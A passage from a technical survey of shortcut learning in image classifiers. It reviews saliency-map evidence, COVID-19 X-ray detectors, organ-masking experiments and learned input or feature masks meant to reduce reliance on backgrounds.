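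They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra images. The tables showed a clear influence of the watermark once about 15% of the zebra images (roughly 7.5% of all training images) had one. Accuracy hardly revealed the shortcut at that level. Even with watermarks on 25% of the zebra images, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between a fully watermarked test set and a clean one. At the highest watermark rates, the difference reached 50 points because the network called every clean image a horse.

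The result shows that maps can be more sensitive than accuracy, but the shortcut was already known. Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" among the twelve part names they gave the segmentation model, and they computed the tables only on images that contained one. A segmentation model can identify parts without being given names, but blur and contrast don't correspond to any obvious part. Methods that don't use maps also need names. *ICON decomposition* (2026) clearly separated a skin-cancer classifier that relied on a planted microscope-lens artefact from a clean one, by measuring the classifier's reliance on a prepared list of concepts.

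In a second experiment, Hinns and Martens used a dataset in which each action usually has its own setting, such as rock walls for climbing. They compared a network trained on these images with one whose training images included some unusual settings. The second network gave more weight to the person in all three actions they show, but the person was the most influential part in only one of the six tables. This comparison requires a less biased network, which an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut usually lacks.

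### Attention-IoU on birds and faces

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, measure how closely a Grad-CAM map matches an object's outline or another Grad-CAM map. They scale both maps so that their values add up to 1, giving P and Q, and compute

Attention-IoU = Σ PQ / Σ ((P + Q)/2)²

with the sums running over all positions. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. If P puts all its weight on one of two patches and Q divides its weight equally, the score is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

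On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21% as the share of birds on matching backgrounds rose from 50% to 100%, with 20 networks trained at each level. The score for overlap with the bird also fell, from 0.72 to 0.42, though not in proportion to accuracy. On CelebA, a dataset of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels per picture, overlap with the relevant facial part did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy.

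In the face experiments, Serianni and colleagues compared each label's map with the map for "male". "Wearing lipstick" had the highest similarity score, 0.94, and its map covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. This suggests that the network used general signs of gender to predict lipstick. But "eyeglasses" scored 0.86, despite being only weakly correlated with "male", so they trained separate networks on faces with and without glasses. In the network trained only on faces with glasses, the map for "male" moved to the mouth. The original network had apparently used different features in the same place for the two labels, so the high score did not indicate a shortcut.

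Blond hair and wavy hair had correlations of similar strength with "male" (0.34 and 0.37), but blond hair's map was closer to the map for "male" (a score of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for wavy hair). When the researchers retrained the networks on samples with weaker or stronger correlations, wavy hair's score changed accordingly but blond hair's did not. They suspect that an unlabelled factor links blond hair to "male". The maps raised this possibility and retraining made it more plausible, but neither identified the factor.

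### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital, so a network could use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the disease. The researchers also built a second dataset from hospitals in one region of Spain, where they expected fewer such differences between positive and negative images.

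Networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their predictive performance on the second, and those trained on the second also did badly on the first. Simpler networks had the same problem. The researchers therefore had reason to suspect a shortcut before they computed saliency maps, for which they used an extension of Integrated Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

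They then trained another kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. This showed a broader range of differences between the sources than the saliency maps alone.

To test whether the classifier used the side markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides the odds by about 280, and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None of these had as large an effect on the positive image, and only about four did on the negative one. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images,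 raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures all come from individual examples.

Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and the difference in shoulder position also appeared in both. A classifier that relied on such a feature could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital without detecting the disease.

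Some shortcuts in these images had no location. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* hid everything outside the lungs before training and testing, and performance on one popular dataset did not change. A ResNet-50 still found 87% of that dataset's positive cases, but only 64% of those in a dataset from another source. The bias was therefore in overall properties such as contrast and noise, which remain in the lungs when the markers are hidden. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked for such properties directly, with networks designed to respond to one at a time. It found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in the public COVIDx dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A saliency map of a classifier that relied on contrast could highlight only the lungs and look medically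 reasonable.

### Classifying X-rays without the lungs

Hiding the relevant organ is a simple way to look for shortcuts without knowing what they are. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did this for five conditions, using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They prepared five versions of the images: one complete, two with the lungs hidden, and two with only the lungs visible. Each pair used the lungs' exact outline in one version and a box around it in the other. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all five.

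The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the training and test images had the same kind of mask, AUCs for effusion (fluid around the lungs) were between 0.85 and 0.93. Even with a box over the lungs, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia.

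The results from these networks show that the part of the image left visible contains information about the label, but a network trained on complete images might not use it. More direct evidence comes from networks trained on complete images, which did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible for all five conditions. When the mask followed the exact outline of the lungs, some AUCs for the lungs alone were close to or below 0.5. The masks may have caused part of the drop, since the networks had not been trained on masked images.

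Some of the remaining evidence may also be medically relevant. An enlarged heart can still be visible when the lungs are hidden, and fluid can extend beyond the mask. A radiology resident identified only 2 of 35 cases in images with the lungs hidden, which suggests that the networks used something else. But the resident also struggled with complete images, partly because the direction of the X-ray beam was not given.

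Tests on another hospital's complete X-rays gave the following AUCs:

| Training images | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Lungs hidden, outline | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Lungs hidden, box | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Only lungs, outline | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Only lungs, box | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

For these three conditions, networks trained on the lungs alone did worse at the other hospital than networks trained on complete images. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, training with a box around the lungs worked about as well as training on complete images (AUCs of 0.60 and 0.59). Training on the lungs alone clearly helped only for pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, where the AUC was 0.60 with the exact outline and 0.56 with complete images. However, the comparison puts all four masked versions at a disadvantage,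 because their networks were trained on partial images and tested on complete ones.

The second task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Doctors compare the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the hollow in its centre. With masks that followed the disc's exact outline, the AUC was 0.78 when only the disc was visible and 0.58 when it was hidden, which suggested that the networks used the right region. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0. It had learned to use the size of the visible area, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. A saliency map that highlights the disc cannot show whether a network uses this shortcut or the correct comparison, because both depend on the same part of the image.

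### Adding noise to the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, compared maps with a direct test of many networks. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes and added random noise either to the object or to the background. If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā is their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

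RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator adjusts for the network's average accuracy under noise, because a network that averages 90% has less room for a gap than one that averages 50%. Accuracies of 90% and 70% give an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, while 60% and 40% give 0.2/1 = 0.2.

Among the ResNets, those trained to resist adversarial perturbations had a much lower RFS than ordinary ones, so they were relatively more sensitive to the background. Vision transformers became relatively less sensitive to the background as the noise grew stronger. Sensitivity also depended on the class. For pictures of ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship.

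The average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar across networks whose RFS values differed widely, so an engineer who compared only the maps might conclude that all the networks relied on the background equally. The maps were more useful for finding which parts of the background mattered. When Moayeri and colleagues sorted the images by how much of the map lay outside the object, the most extreme cases suggested water as a shortcut for ships, and twigs and bird feeders as shortcuts for birds.

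Noise is also an imperfect test, because it leaves much of the background recognisable and can lower the accuracy of a network that doesn't use the background as evidence. In a separate test with plain grey backgrounds, ResNets trained to resist adversarial perturbations were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy, so their low RFS is less likely to come only from the noise.

### From a marked region to an experiment

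A saliency map can suggest where a shortcut might be, but the map alone can't establish that the classifier depends on that region, because the maps of normal models also marked tags those models didn't use. It also can't show whether the region's size, colour or sharpness matters, and a map without suspicious regions doesn't rule out a shortcut. To establish dependence, someone has to change the suspected feature, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and measure the prediction again. Training a mask on a fixed classifier already includes a test of this kind, but it tests the region together with whatever fills the hidden part.

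The change also needs a control, because almost any edit can affect a classifier. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) measures reliance on a lesion in a breast scan by filling it in from the surrounding tissue, then subtracting the average effect of filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses edits to find unusual reliance in classifiers that receive both an image and text. By comparing inputs with a reference group, it flagged every case with a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a planted text shortcut, with no false alarms. The groups were small, at most 15 inputs each.

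An edit is uninformative if the classifier gives nearly the same answer to every edited image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-generated pictures, requires a map to identify influential regions better than the best trivial control under more than one kind of edit. No map met this standard for a detector that labelled 96 of 100 edited images as real, but most of the same maps met it for another detector. The real and generated pictures had gone through different processing, which left traces that the detector could use to tell them apart. Removing one trace only made the detector rely on another, so correcting a confirmed shortcut may leave others in place.

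## Input masks trained to help a classifier on swapped backgrounds

When an experiment confirms that a classifier relies on backgrounds, a direct remedy is to hide most of each background from it. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching with Commentaries*, trained a masking network that hides all but one part of each image from a classifier. They tested it on TravelingBirds, where each species has one kind of background in training and another at test time. They use "commentary" to mean learned information that helps to train a network, such as a mask, a weight for each training image, or a recipe for blending pairs of images. They suggest storing commentaries with a dataset so that anyone who trains a new network on it can reuse them.

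### A spot of fixed width

The masking network is a U-Net, like Dabkowski and Gal's, but its output is much simpler. It spreads a probability over the positions in the image, and the average position becomes the centre c of a round spot. With the peak scaled to 1, the mask value at pixel p is

m(p) = exp(−|p − c|² / 2σ²)

This is a Gaussian, or bell curve, in two dimensions. The network chooses only the centre. Raghu and colleagues set the standard deviation σ in advance, at 50 pixels for bird images of 224 by 224 pixels. The mask then fades as follows:

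| Distance from the centre (pixels) | Mask value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 150 | 0.01 |

If the spot is in the middle of the picture, the mask averages about 0.30 and exceeds 0.5 over 22% of the area. The corners almost vanish, but the background pattern 100 pixels from the centre keeps about a seventh of its original contrast, and the classifier can learn to amplify it. Zhmoginov and colleagues chose hard masks to prevent this.

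The fixed shape also helps because the spot cannot grow to cover the whole picture, so training needs no area penalty, and because the spot can encode little information about the label.

### Training on two levels

The simplest way to train the masking network would be to adjust it and the classifier together on the training images. Raghu and colleagues used two levels instead. The classifier, which they call the student, is a ResNet-18 with parameters θ, and the masking network has parameters φ. L_T is the loss on masked training images, and L_V is the loss on masked validation images, which the student does not train on:

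θ̂(φ) = argmin over θ of L_T(θ, φ)

φ̂ = argmin over φ of L_V(θ̂(φ), φ)

The first line trains the student for a given masking network. The second line searches for the masking network whose student does best on the validation images.

Moving a spot affects the validation loss in two ways. It changes the validation images themselves, and it changes what the student learned from the training images. The gradient therefore has two terms:

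dL_V/dφ = ∂L_V/∂φ + ∂L_V/∂θ̂ · ∂θ̂/∂φ

Raghu and colleagues' general formula has only the second term, which is enough when a commentary affects only training. They also apply their masks to the validation images, so the first term exists too.

The difficult factor is ∂θ̂/∂φ, the change in the trained student when the masks change. One way to compute it is to store every step of the student's training and differentiate back through all of them, but this takes too much memory for a large network. For the masks, Raghu and colleagues followed Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, who use the implicit function theorem. At the end of training, the gradient ∂L_T/∂θ is zero. It must stay zero after a small change in φ, so the student's parameters have to move by just enough to cancel the effect of that change:

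H · ∂θ̂/∂φ + ∂²L_T/∂θ∂φ = 0, and therefore ∂θ̂/∂φ = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L_T/∂θ∂φ

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the training loss for every pair of student parameters. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has over 100 trillion entries and is far too large to invert. The Neumann series gives an approximation:

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

The identity matrix I leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Raghu and colleagues kept only one term, which amounts to replacing H⁻¹ with I.

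A student with one parameter shows the error from keeping only the first term of the series. Let the training loss be ¼(θ − φ)². The loss is smallest at θ̂ = φ, so the true derivative ∂θ̂/∂φ is 1. Here H is 0.5 and the mixed derivative is −0.5. The full series, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, sums to 2, and multiplying it by 0.5, the mixed derivative with its sign flipped, gives the correct answer of 1. The first term alone gives 0.5, which has the right sign but half the size. With millions of parameters, the error varies between directions, so the approximate gradient can also point in a somewhat wrong direction.

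Lorraine and colleagues measured the effect in a related task, in which a network learned to distort CIFAR-10 training images in useful ways. Test accuracy was 92.6% without this network, 94.1% when the identity matrix replaced H⁻¹, and 94.6% with three terms of the series. The identity matrix, which takes the least computation, therefore gave three quarters of the gain achieved with three terms.

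Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The masking network places a spot on each image in a batch of training images, and the student takes one gradient step on the masked batch.
2. The student classifies masked validation images, which gives the validation loss and its gradient.
3. The masking network takes one step to lower the validation loss, using the approximation above.
4. The cycle repeats with the updated student.

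Let g_T and g_V be the gradients of the training and validation losses with respect to the student's parameters. Under the one-term approximation, the second part of the gradient is the derivative of −g_V · g_T with respect to φ, with g_V held fixed. A step that lowers the validation loss therefore moves the spots so that g_T aligns more closely with g_V. This means the masking network learns to show the student things that also help on the validation images.

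The theorem assumes a fully trained student, but the student here has taken only one more training step. Raghu and colleagues also note that masks learned alongside one student may not suit another. To check, they froze the masking network and trained three new students with its masks. The accuracies below are averages over these three students.

### Digits, hearts and small photographs

The first test used images of 56 by 56 pixels, each with a red digit and a blue digit in different quarters. The red digit determined the label, and the trained masks covered it. With σ at 15 pixels, a spot on the red digit dims the centre of a digit in the next quarter to about 18% of its original brightness. In chest X-rays labelled for an enlarged heart, the masks covered the area around the heart. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes, they covered animals'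 faces, camels' humps and the bodies of vehicles.

Raghu and colleagues judged these masks by eye, and some of the examples are more informative than others. The heart is near the middle of most chest X-rays, so a fixed central spot would also cover it. The red digit moves from image to image, so the network must have learned to find it. The CIFAR masks hide very little, because σ is 15 pixels in an image 32 pixels wide. When the spot is in the middle, even the corners keep 32% of their brightness.

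For CIFAR, they also compared the learned masks with two controls. One put the spot at a random position. The other shuffled the learned masks among the images, which kept the overall distribution of positions but broke the link between each mask and its image. The unmasked accuracies come from their experiments on blending images, which used the same type of network and the same training settings.

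| Mask | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| Learned | 93.0 | 73.2 |
| Learned, shuffled among images | 91.7 | 71.5 |
| Random position | 92.2 | 71.3 |

Shuffling the masks among images lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while the standard deviation between students was at most 0.44 points, so matching the mask to the image clearly mattered. Shuffling would have made no difference if the network had put every spot in the middle. This control cannot separate the value of the visible pixels from any information in the spot's position, because shuffling destroys both.

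The learned masks still did worse than no mask, by about 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100. Raghu and colleagues did not expect a gain here, because the background of an ordinary photograph may help identify the object.

### Results on TravelingBirds

Hiding the background should help at test time on TravelingBirds. The validation images pair species with the same scenes as the training images. Raghu and colleagues trained a masking network on this data, froze it, and compared new student models, pretrained on ImageNet, with and without its masks.

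| Student | Validation accuracy, training backgrounds (%) | Test accuracy, shuffled backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 78.8 | 25.8 |
| Learned mask | 74.7 | 30.5 |

The improvement on the test images is large compared with the standard deviation between students, which was at most 0.6 points. The correct species was also among the student's five best guesses in 61.6% of test images, compared with 57.0% before. Validation accuracy fell by about four points, which Raghu and colleagues attribute to the student receiving only a limited region of each image.

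Most of the problem remained. The drop from validation to test accuracy shrank from 53 points to 44, and the student with masks still misclassified about seven in ten test images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* had already reported a larger gain on the same benchmark without any mask, from 37.3% to 51.8% test accuracy. Its networks first predict 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then use these to predict the species. Several species share each attribute, so it appears on several kinds of background during training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them. This method needs attribute labels for training, while Raghu and colleagues' method needs only species labels. The baselines also differ by more than ten points, so the two gains are only roughly comparable.

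### What the training objective rewards

Most of the masks covered the bird, and Raghu and colleagues take the results as a sign that masks help networks rely on more robust features. But nothing in the training objective pushes the masking network to favour the bird over the background. The black-billed cuckoo appears on forest paths in both the training and the validation images, so a student that recognises the path does well on both. A spot on the path can therefore teach the student something that lowers the validation loss.

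The validation set protects only against patterns that occur by chance in the training images and nowhere else, and this protection is limited if the set is small. Lorraine and colleagues used their method to tune more than 50 million settings of a network on 50 training and 50 validation images from CIFAR-10. The network classified every validation image correctly but did much worse on test images.

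Several other mechanisms could explain the gain on TravelingBirds, but these are inferences from the method's design that Raghu and colleagues did not test.

One possibility is that birds tend to be near the middle of the picture, so almost any central spot would hide more of the background than of the bird. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) measured how well a fixed Gaussian at the image centre locates the birds in CUB, the source of the birds in TravelingBirds. At the best threshold, the box drawn around this spot matched the bird's true box in 59.7% of images. Class activation mapping, which Grad-CAM developed from, averaged 68.8% over three networks. An extended study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), repeated the comparison using pixel average precision and got 55.9 for the central Gaussian and 70.8 for class activation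 mapping. A fixed central spot therefore locates birds fairly well, and should do so in TravelingBirds too if the birds kept their positions when they were pasted onto new scenes.

Another possible explanation is that a bird is more compact than a scene. A spot with a radius of 60 pixels can hold most of a small bird, including the colours that distinguish its species. A spot of the same size on the background might show only leaves, which could belong to several of the 200 types of scene. A limited view may therefore be more useful on the bird, even when the whole background is just as predictive. The student's earlier training on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird classes, would strengthen the preference for birds.

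Hiding parts of the training images may help no matter which parts the masks cover. Raghu and colleagues compare their random masks to very aggressive random cropping. Random cropping is a common way to make a network depend less on any one part of an image.

They ran the random and shuffled controls on CIFAR but not on the birds, and did not try a fixed central spot on either. If students trained with a central spot of the same width also scored about 30%, learning where to look would have contributed nothing to the gain. For a further comparison, CUB's outlines could be used to centre each spot on the bird's true position.

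The two-level method could penalise reliance on backgrounds if its validation loss did. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) use such a loss in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, though not for masks. Their lower level trains the last layer of a classifier, and their upper level adjusts the rest of the network to minimise the loss of the worst validation group. Suppose the validation losses on Waterbirds are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.6 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water. Weighted by the groups' shares of the training set, the average is only about 0.1, so changing the network can lower it only slightly. The worst-group loss is 1.5, and lowering it requires the network to recognise waterbirds on land better. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (2023) also uses two levels. It learns a weight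 for each training image, and its outer level measures how far the trained model relies on spurious features.

Neither approach would work on TravelingBirds as it stands, because no validation image shows a bird on an unusual background. Someone would have to add such images, but the masking network would then learn from examples of the background shift, which Raghu and colleagues reserved for the test set.

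### Noise in place of the hidden background

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, published in August 2026, use masks of any shape and fill the hidden part with noise. Their masking network is again a U-Net, but it gives every pixel its own value. It trains together with a ResNet-18 classifier on ordinary training images, without a second level. For an image x and a mask M, the classifier receives

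x_masked = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ N, where N = Gaussian noise × SD(x) + mean(x)

SD(x) and mean(x) are the standard deviation and average of the image's pixel values. Formby and colleagues chose this fill because blacked-out areas would make the masked images very different from ordinary ones.

The noise also makes a soft mask more effective. When a mask only multiplies the image, a value of 0.1 leaves the pattern at a tenth of its strength with nothing to obscure it. With the noise fill, the same pattern is mixed with noise weighted nine times as heavily, and amplifying the pattern amplifies the noise too. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) had used the same kind of mixture inside a fixed classifier, on its feature maps instead of the image. It adjusted the mixture to keep the class score high while letting through as little information as possible. Regions that let nothing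 through are provably unnecessary for the prediction, although the classifier may still use them when there is no noise.

The formula leaves two ways for the background to reach Formby and colleagues' classifier. First, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels out over a wide area. If a block of 10 by 10 pixels is one standard deviation brighter than the image average and has a mask value of 0.1, its average brightness rises by 0.1 standard deviations, while the noise in that average is only about 0.09 standard deviations. A broad stretch of sky could therefore remain detectable even though its details are gone. Second, the noise has the image's own average and contrast, so a picture that is mostly snow gets bright noise even where the mask is exactly 0. Schulz and colleagues' noise avoids this second problem because its average and variance describe each feature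 in general, not the particular image.

### A penalty against dimming

An L1 penalty, which here is the average mask value, is a common way to keep a mask small. A mask of 0.29 everywhere incurs the same penalty as one that keeps 29% of the pixels and hides the rest. If the mask only multiplies the image, the uniform mask dims every pixel equally, and the classifier can undo the dimming. The network can therefore lower the penalty without choosing any region.

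Formby and colleagues instead specify how the mask values should be distributed. Their target is a Beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.5, whose density is proportional to

m^(−0.8) · (1 − m)^(−0.5)

This density is high near 0 and 1 and low in between, with an average of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.35. The method fits a Beta distribution to each mask, with the same average and variance as the mask's values. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution is from the target. A mask that matches the target has a penalty of 0. If the values have the right average but a standard deviation of only 0.1, the penalty is about 1.5, and at a standard deviation of 0.01 it is about 3.9. Uniform dimming therefore gets a high penalty. A perfectly hard mask does too, so the masks keep soft edges.

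An L1 penalty allows dimming but does not force it. Dabkowski and Gal penalised the average mask value and still got clear masks. A noise fill also makes dimming less useful, since a uniform mask value of 0.29 would hide most of the detail in noise. Formby and colleagues did not train a version with an L1 penalty or one with a black fill, so their experiments do not show how much their choice of penalty or fill contributed.

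The target also doesn't depend on what the pixels contain. Ultrasound scans have large black borders, so the masks could meet the target by hiding the borders, and they often kept the whole central part of the scan.

### Removing one loss at a time

The full objective has five terms with equal weights. Two are classification losses, one for the masked image and one for the original. Another two are the sparsity penalty just described and a smoothness penalty like Dabkowski and Gal's. The consistency term is the squared difference between the classifier's internal summaries of the masked and the original image. Formby and colleagues removed terms in turn on CIFAR-100:

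| Terms removed | Accuracy without the mask (%) | Accuracy with the mask (%) | Insertion score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 67.2 | 61.1 |
| Sparsity | 74.9 | 74.9 | 27.4 |
| Smoothness | 74.6 | 67.3 | 58.9 |
| Consistency | 73.0 | 65.3 | 59.2 |
| Masked classification | 72.6 | 61.3 | 58.6 |
| Sparsity, smoothness and consistency | 75.0 | 75.0 | 27.8 |

The sparsity term makes the masks selective. Without it, the masks were almost uniformly white, accuracy with the mask rose by nearly eight points, and the insertion score fell by more than half. The consistency and masked-classification terms mainly help the classifier handle masked images. Formby and colleagues write that the smoothness term improves both accuracy and the masks, but accuracy was slightly higher without it. In these figures, the term improved only the insertion score.

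### The accuracy cost on ordinary images

Formby and colleagues also compared their classifier with a plain ResNet-18 on five tasks, three of them medical:

| Task | Plain ResNet-18 (%) | Their classifier, no mask (%) | Their classifier, with mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.2 | 69.8 | 68.0 |
| Lung CT scans | 72.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Brain MRI scans | 88.2 | 87.1 | 86.0 |
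| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 |

The mask lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on CIFAR-100 but only 2.2 on ImageNet. Formby and colleagues suggest that the drop shrinks as images and datasets get larger. Raghu and colleagues' masks lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only about 1.6 points, probably because their wide spots leave most of a tiny image visible. A small drop may therefore mean only that a mask hides little, which could also explain the small drop on ultrasound.

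### Insertion and deletion

The classifier can only use what the masked image contains, so the visible region and its noise fill are sufficient for the masked prediction, but that region may not explain the prediction for the original image. Formby and colleagues tested this with insertion and deletion scores on 500 ImageNet images, using their classifier without the mask. They ranked pixels by mask value and filled in missing pixels with the same kind of noise. For comparison, they ranked pixels by occlusion, which covers one small window of the image at a time and records how much the class probability falls.

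| Ranking | Insertion (%, higher is better) | Deletion (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 57.5 | 16.0 |
| Occlusion | 57.2 | 18.7 |

The learned masks did somewhat better than occlusion on deletion, and the insertion scores were nearly equal. Occlusion found the most important pixels faster, with steeper curves over roughly the first 20% of pixels, but the mask then overtook it. This fits the training objective, whose sparsity term rewards a clear division into visible and hidden areas more than a fine ranking within the visible area. Formby and colleagues used this test to compare the masks only with occlusion, and they compared them with Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients only by eye.

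When pixels were restored in the order the mask ranked them, the class probability levelled off after about half were back. The average mask value was also about 0.5, well above the target of 0.29, so the pressure to classify correctly had evidently outweighed part of the sparsity penalty. These masks typically leave much of the image visible.

### With and without the mask at test time

To test the classifiers on new backgrounds, Formby and colleagues cut out ImageNet objects along their outlines and pasted each onto one of ten scenes, such as a desert, a lake or a city. The plain ResNet-18 scored 57.2%. Their classifier scored 60.0% with the mask and 57.3% without it. In one example, the plain network classified a jay on a beach as a sea lion, while their classifier with the mask classified it correctly.

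Compared with the plain network, the mask lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on ordinary images and raised it by 2.7 on swapped backgrounds. As with TravelingBirds, the learned mask was not compared with a central or random one. A central mask might also help here, because objects in ImageNet tend to be in the middle too. The artificial edges of pasted objects could make them easier for the masking network to find than objects in real photographs.

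The 7,500 difficult photographs in ImageNet-A have no pasted edges. They show objects in misleading settings, such as a dragonfly on a patterned chair. The plain network scored 1.98%, and Formby and colleagues' classifier scored 2.09% with the mask and 1.87% without it. The masked classifier's lead over the plain network is about eight photographs, which could easily be chance. The test is so hard for these networks that all three scores are close to zero, so it reveals little about masks.

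Comparing results with and without the mask is more informative, because the classifier's parameters are the same in both cases. This classifier was trained with a masked copy of every image, and was trained to represent the masked and unmasked copies similarly. But without the mask, it did no better on new backgrounds than a network trained without masked images. The gain therefore came from hiding part of the test image, and the classifier had not learned to ignore backgrounds without the mask.

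A possible reason is that one term of the training objective rewards correct answers on whole images, and the background helps the classifier get those answers in ordinary training photographs. The consistency term only weakly discourages using the background, because the masks leave much of the image visible and the summaries can agree while both include background information. Dropping the loss on whole images would remove the incentive to use the background, but the classifier would then be unprepared for unmasked photographs. Raghu and colleagues trained their student models only on masked images and reported no accuracy for them on unmasked images.

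If the mask is still needed at test time, every prediction depends on a second network. Roder and Schweighofer rejected this approach because it requires reliable extraction of the object at test time and adds computation to each prediction. Extraction may be especially unreliable when backgrounds change, because the masking network learned from the same photographs as the classifier. If it has learned to find jays among branches, it may misplace the mask when a jay is on a beach, and the classifier would then receive the wrong part of the picture.

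## Masks inside the network, learned from labels alone

The input masks of Raghu and colleagues and of Formby and colleagues raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds by a few points and lowered it on ordinary images by about as much. *AIM* (Alshami and colleagues, 2025) puts the masks inside the classifier instead. The network processes the whole photograph, and hard masks then blank out parts of its feature maps before the final decision. Training uses only the image labels, without object outlines or any information about which backgrounds are misleading. On the hardest bird test, the method nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

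### Two pathways

A convolutional network works in stages, and each stage turns a grid of features into a coarser one. In ConvNeXt-tiny, the main network in these experiments, the grids have 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions. The coarse grids are better for recognising what is in the picture, and the fine ones for locating it. Alshami and colleagues call the normal route through these stages the bottom-up pathway and leave it unmasked.

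A second route, the top-down pathway, starts at the 7 by 7 grid and works back towards the finer ones. At each grid, a few extra layers process the features, and a small network called a mask estimator decides which positions to keep. The result is

O = T(S) ⊙ B

where S is the grid of features from the bottom-up pathway, T is the extra processing and B is the mask of zeros and ones. The network then enlarges O to the size of the next finer grid and adds it to that grid's own masked features. The last sum goes to the final classifier. One version stops at the 14 by 14 grid and has two masks. Another continues to the 28 by 28 grid and has three. Neither adds more than 16% to the computation or 10% to the number of parameters.

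The network adds the grids together, so a position is blank in the sum only if every mask hides it. Two masks that each keep a quarter of the image leave half of it visible if those quarters don't overlap.

### Training the masks

The mask estimator combines the features around each position with an average over the whole grid, and Gumbel-softmax turns the resulting scores into a hard mask. Each stage has its own classifier, which predicts the label from that stage's masked features alone. The classification loss trains the mask estimator along with the other layers, and the estimator receives no information about where the object is. If a mask hides features that are useful for predicting the label, the loss rises and the gradient updates the estimator to restore them.

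The classification loss gives little reason to hide anything, so for the tests on swapped backgrounds Alshami and colleagues added an area penalty:

total loss = sum of the classification losses + 6 · Σ (r − τ)²

Here r is the share of positions that a mask keeps, τ is the target share, and Σ runs over the masks. The target starts at 100% and falls a little with each pass through the training images until it reaches 25% or 35%, where it stays. A mask that keeps 60% of the positions adds nothing to the loss while the target is 60%, but adds 0.74 once the target is 25%. Lowering the target gradually, called annealing, gives the network time to adjust.

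They also write that the masks become sparse without any penalty. This is only loosely true on Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation. Masks trained without the penalty scored 71 on a scale where 100 means nothing is hidden, compared with 18 for masks trained towards the 25% target.

### Results on swapped backgrounds

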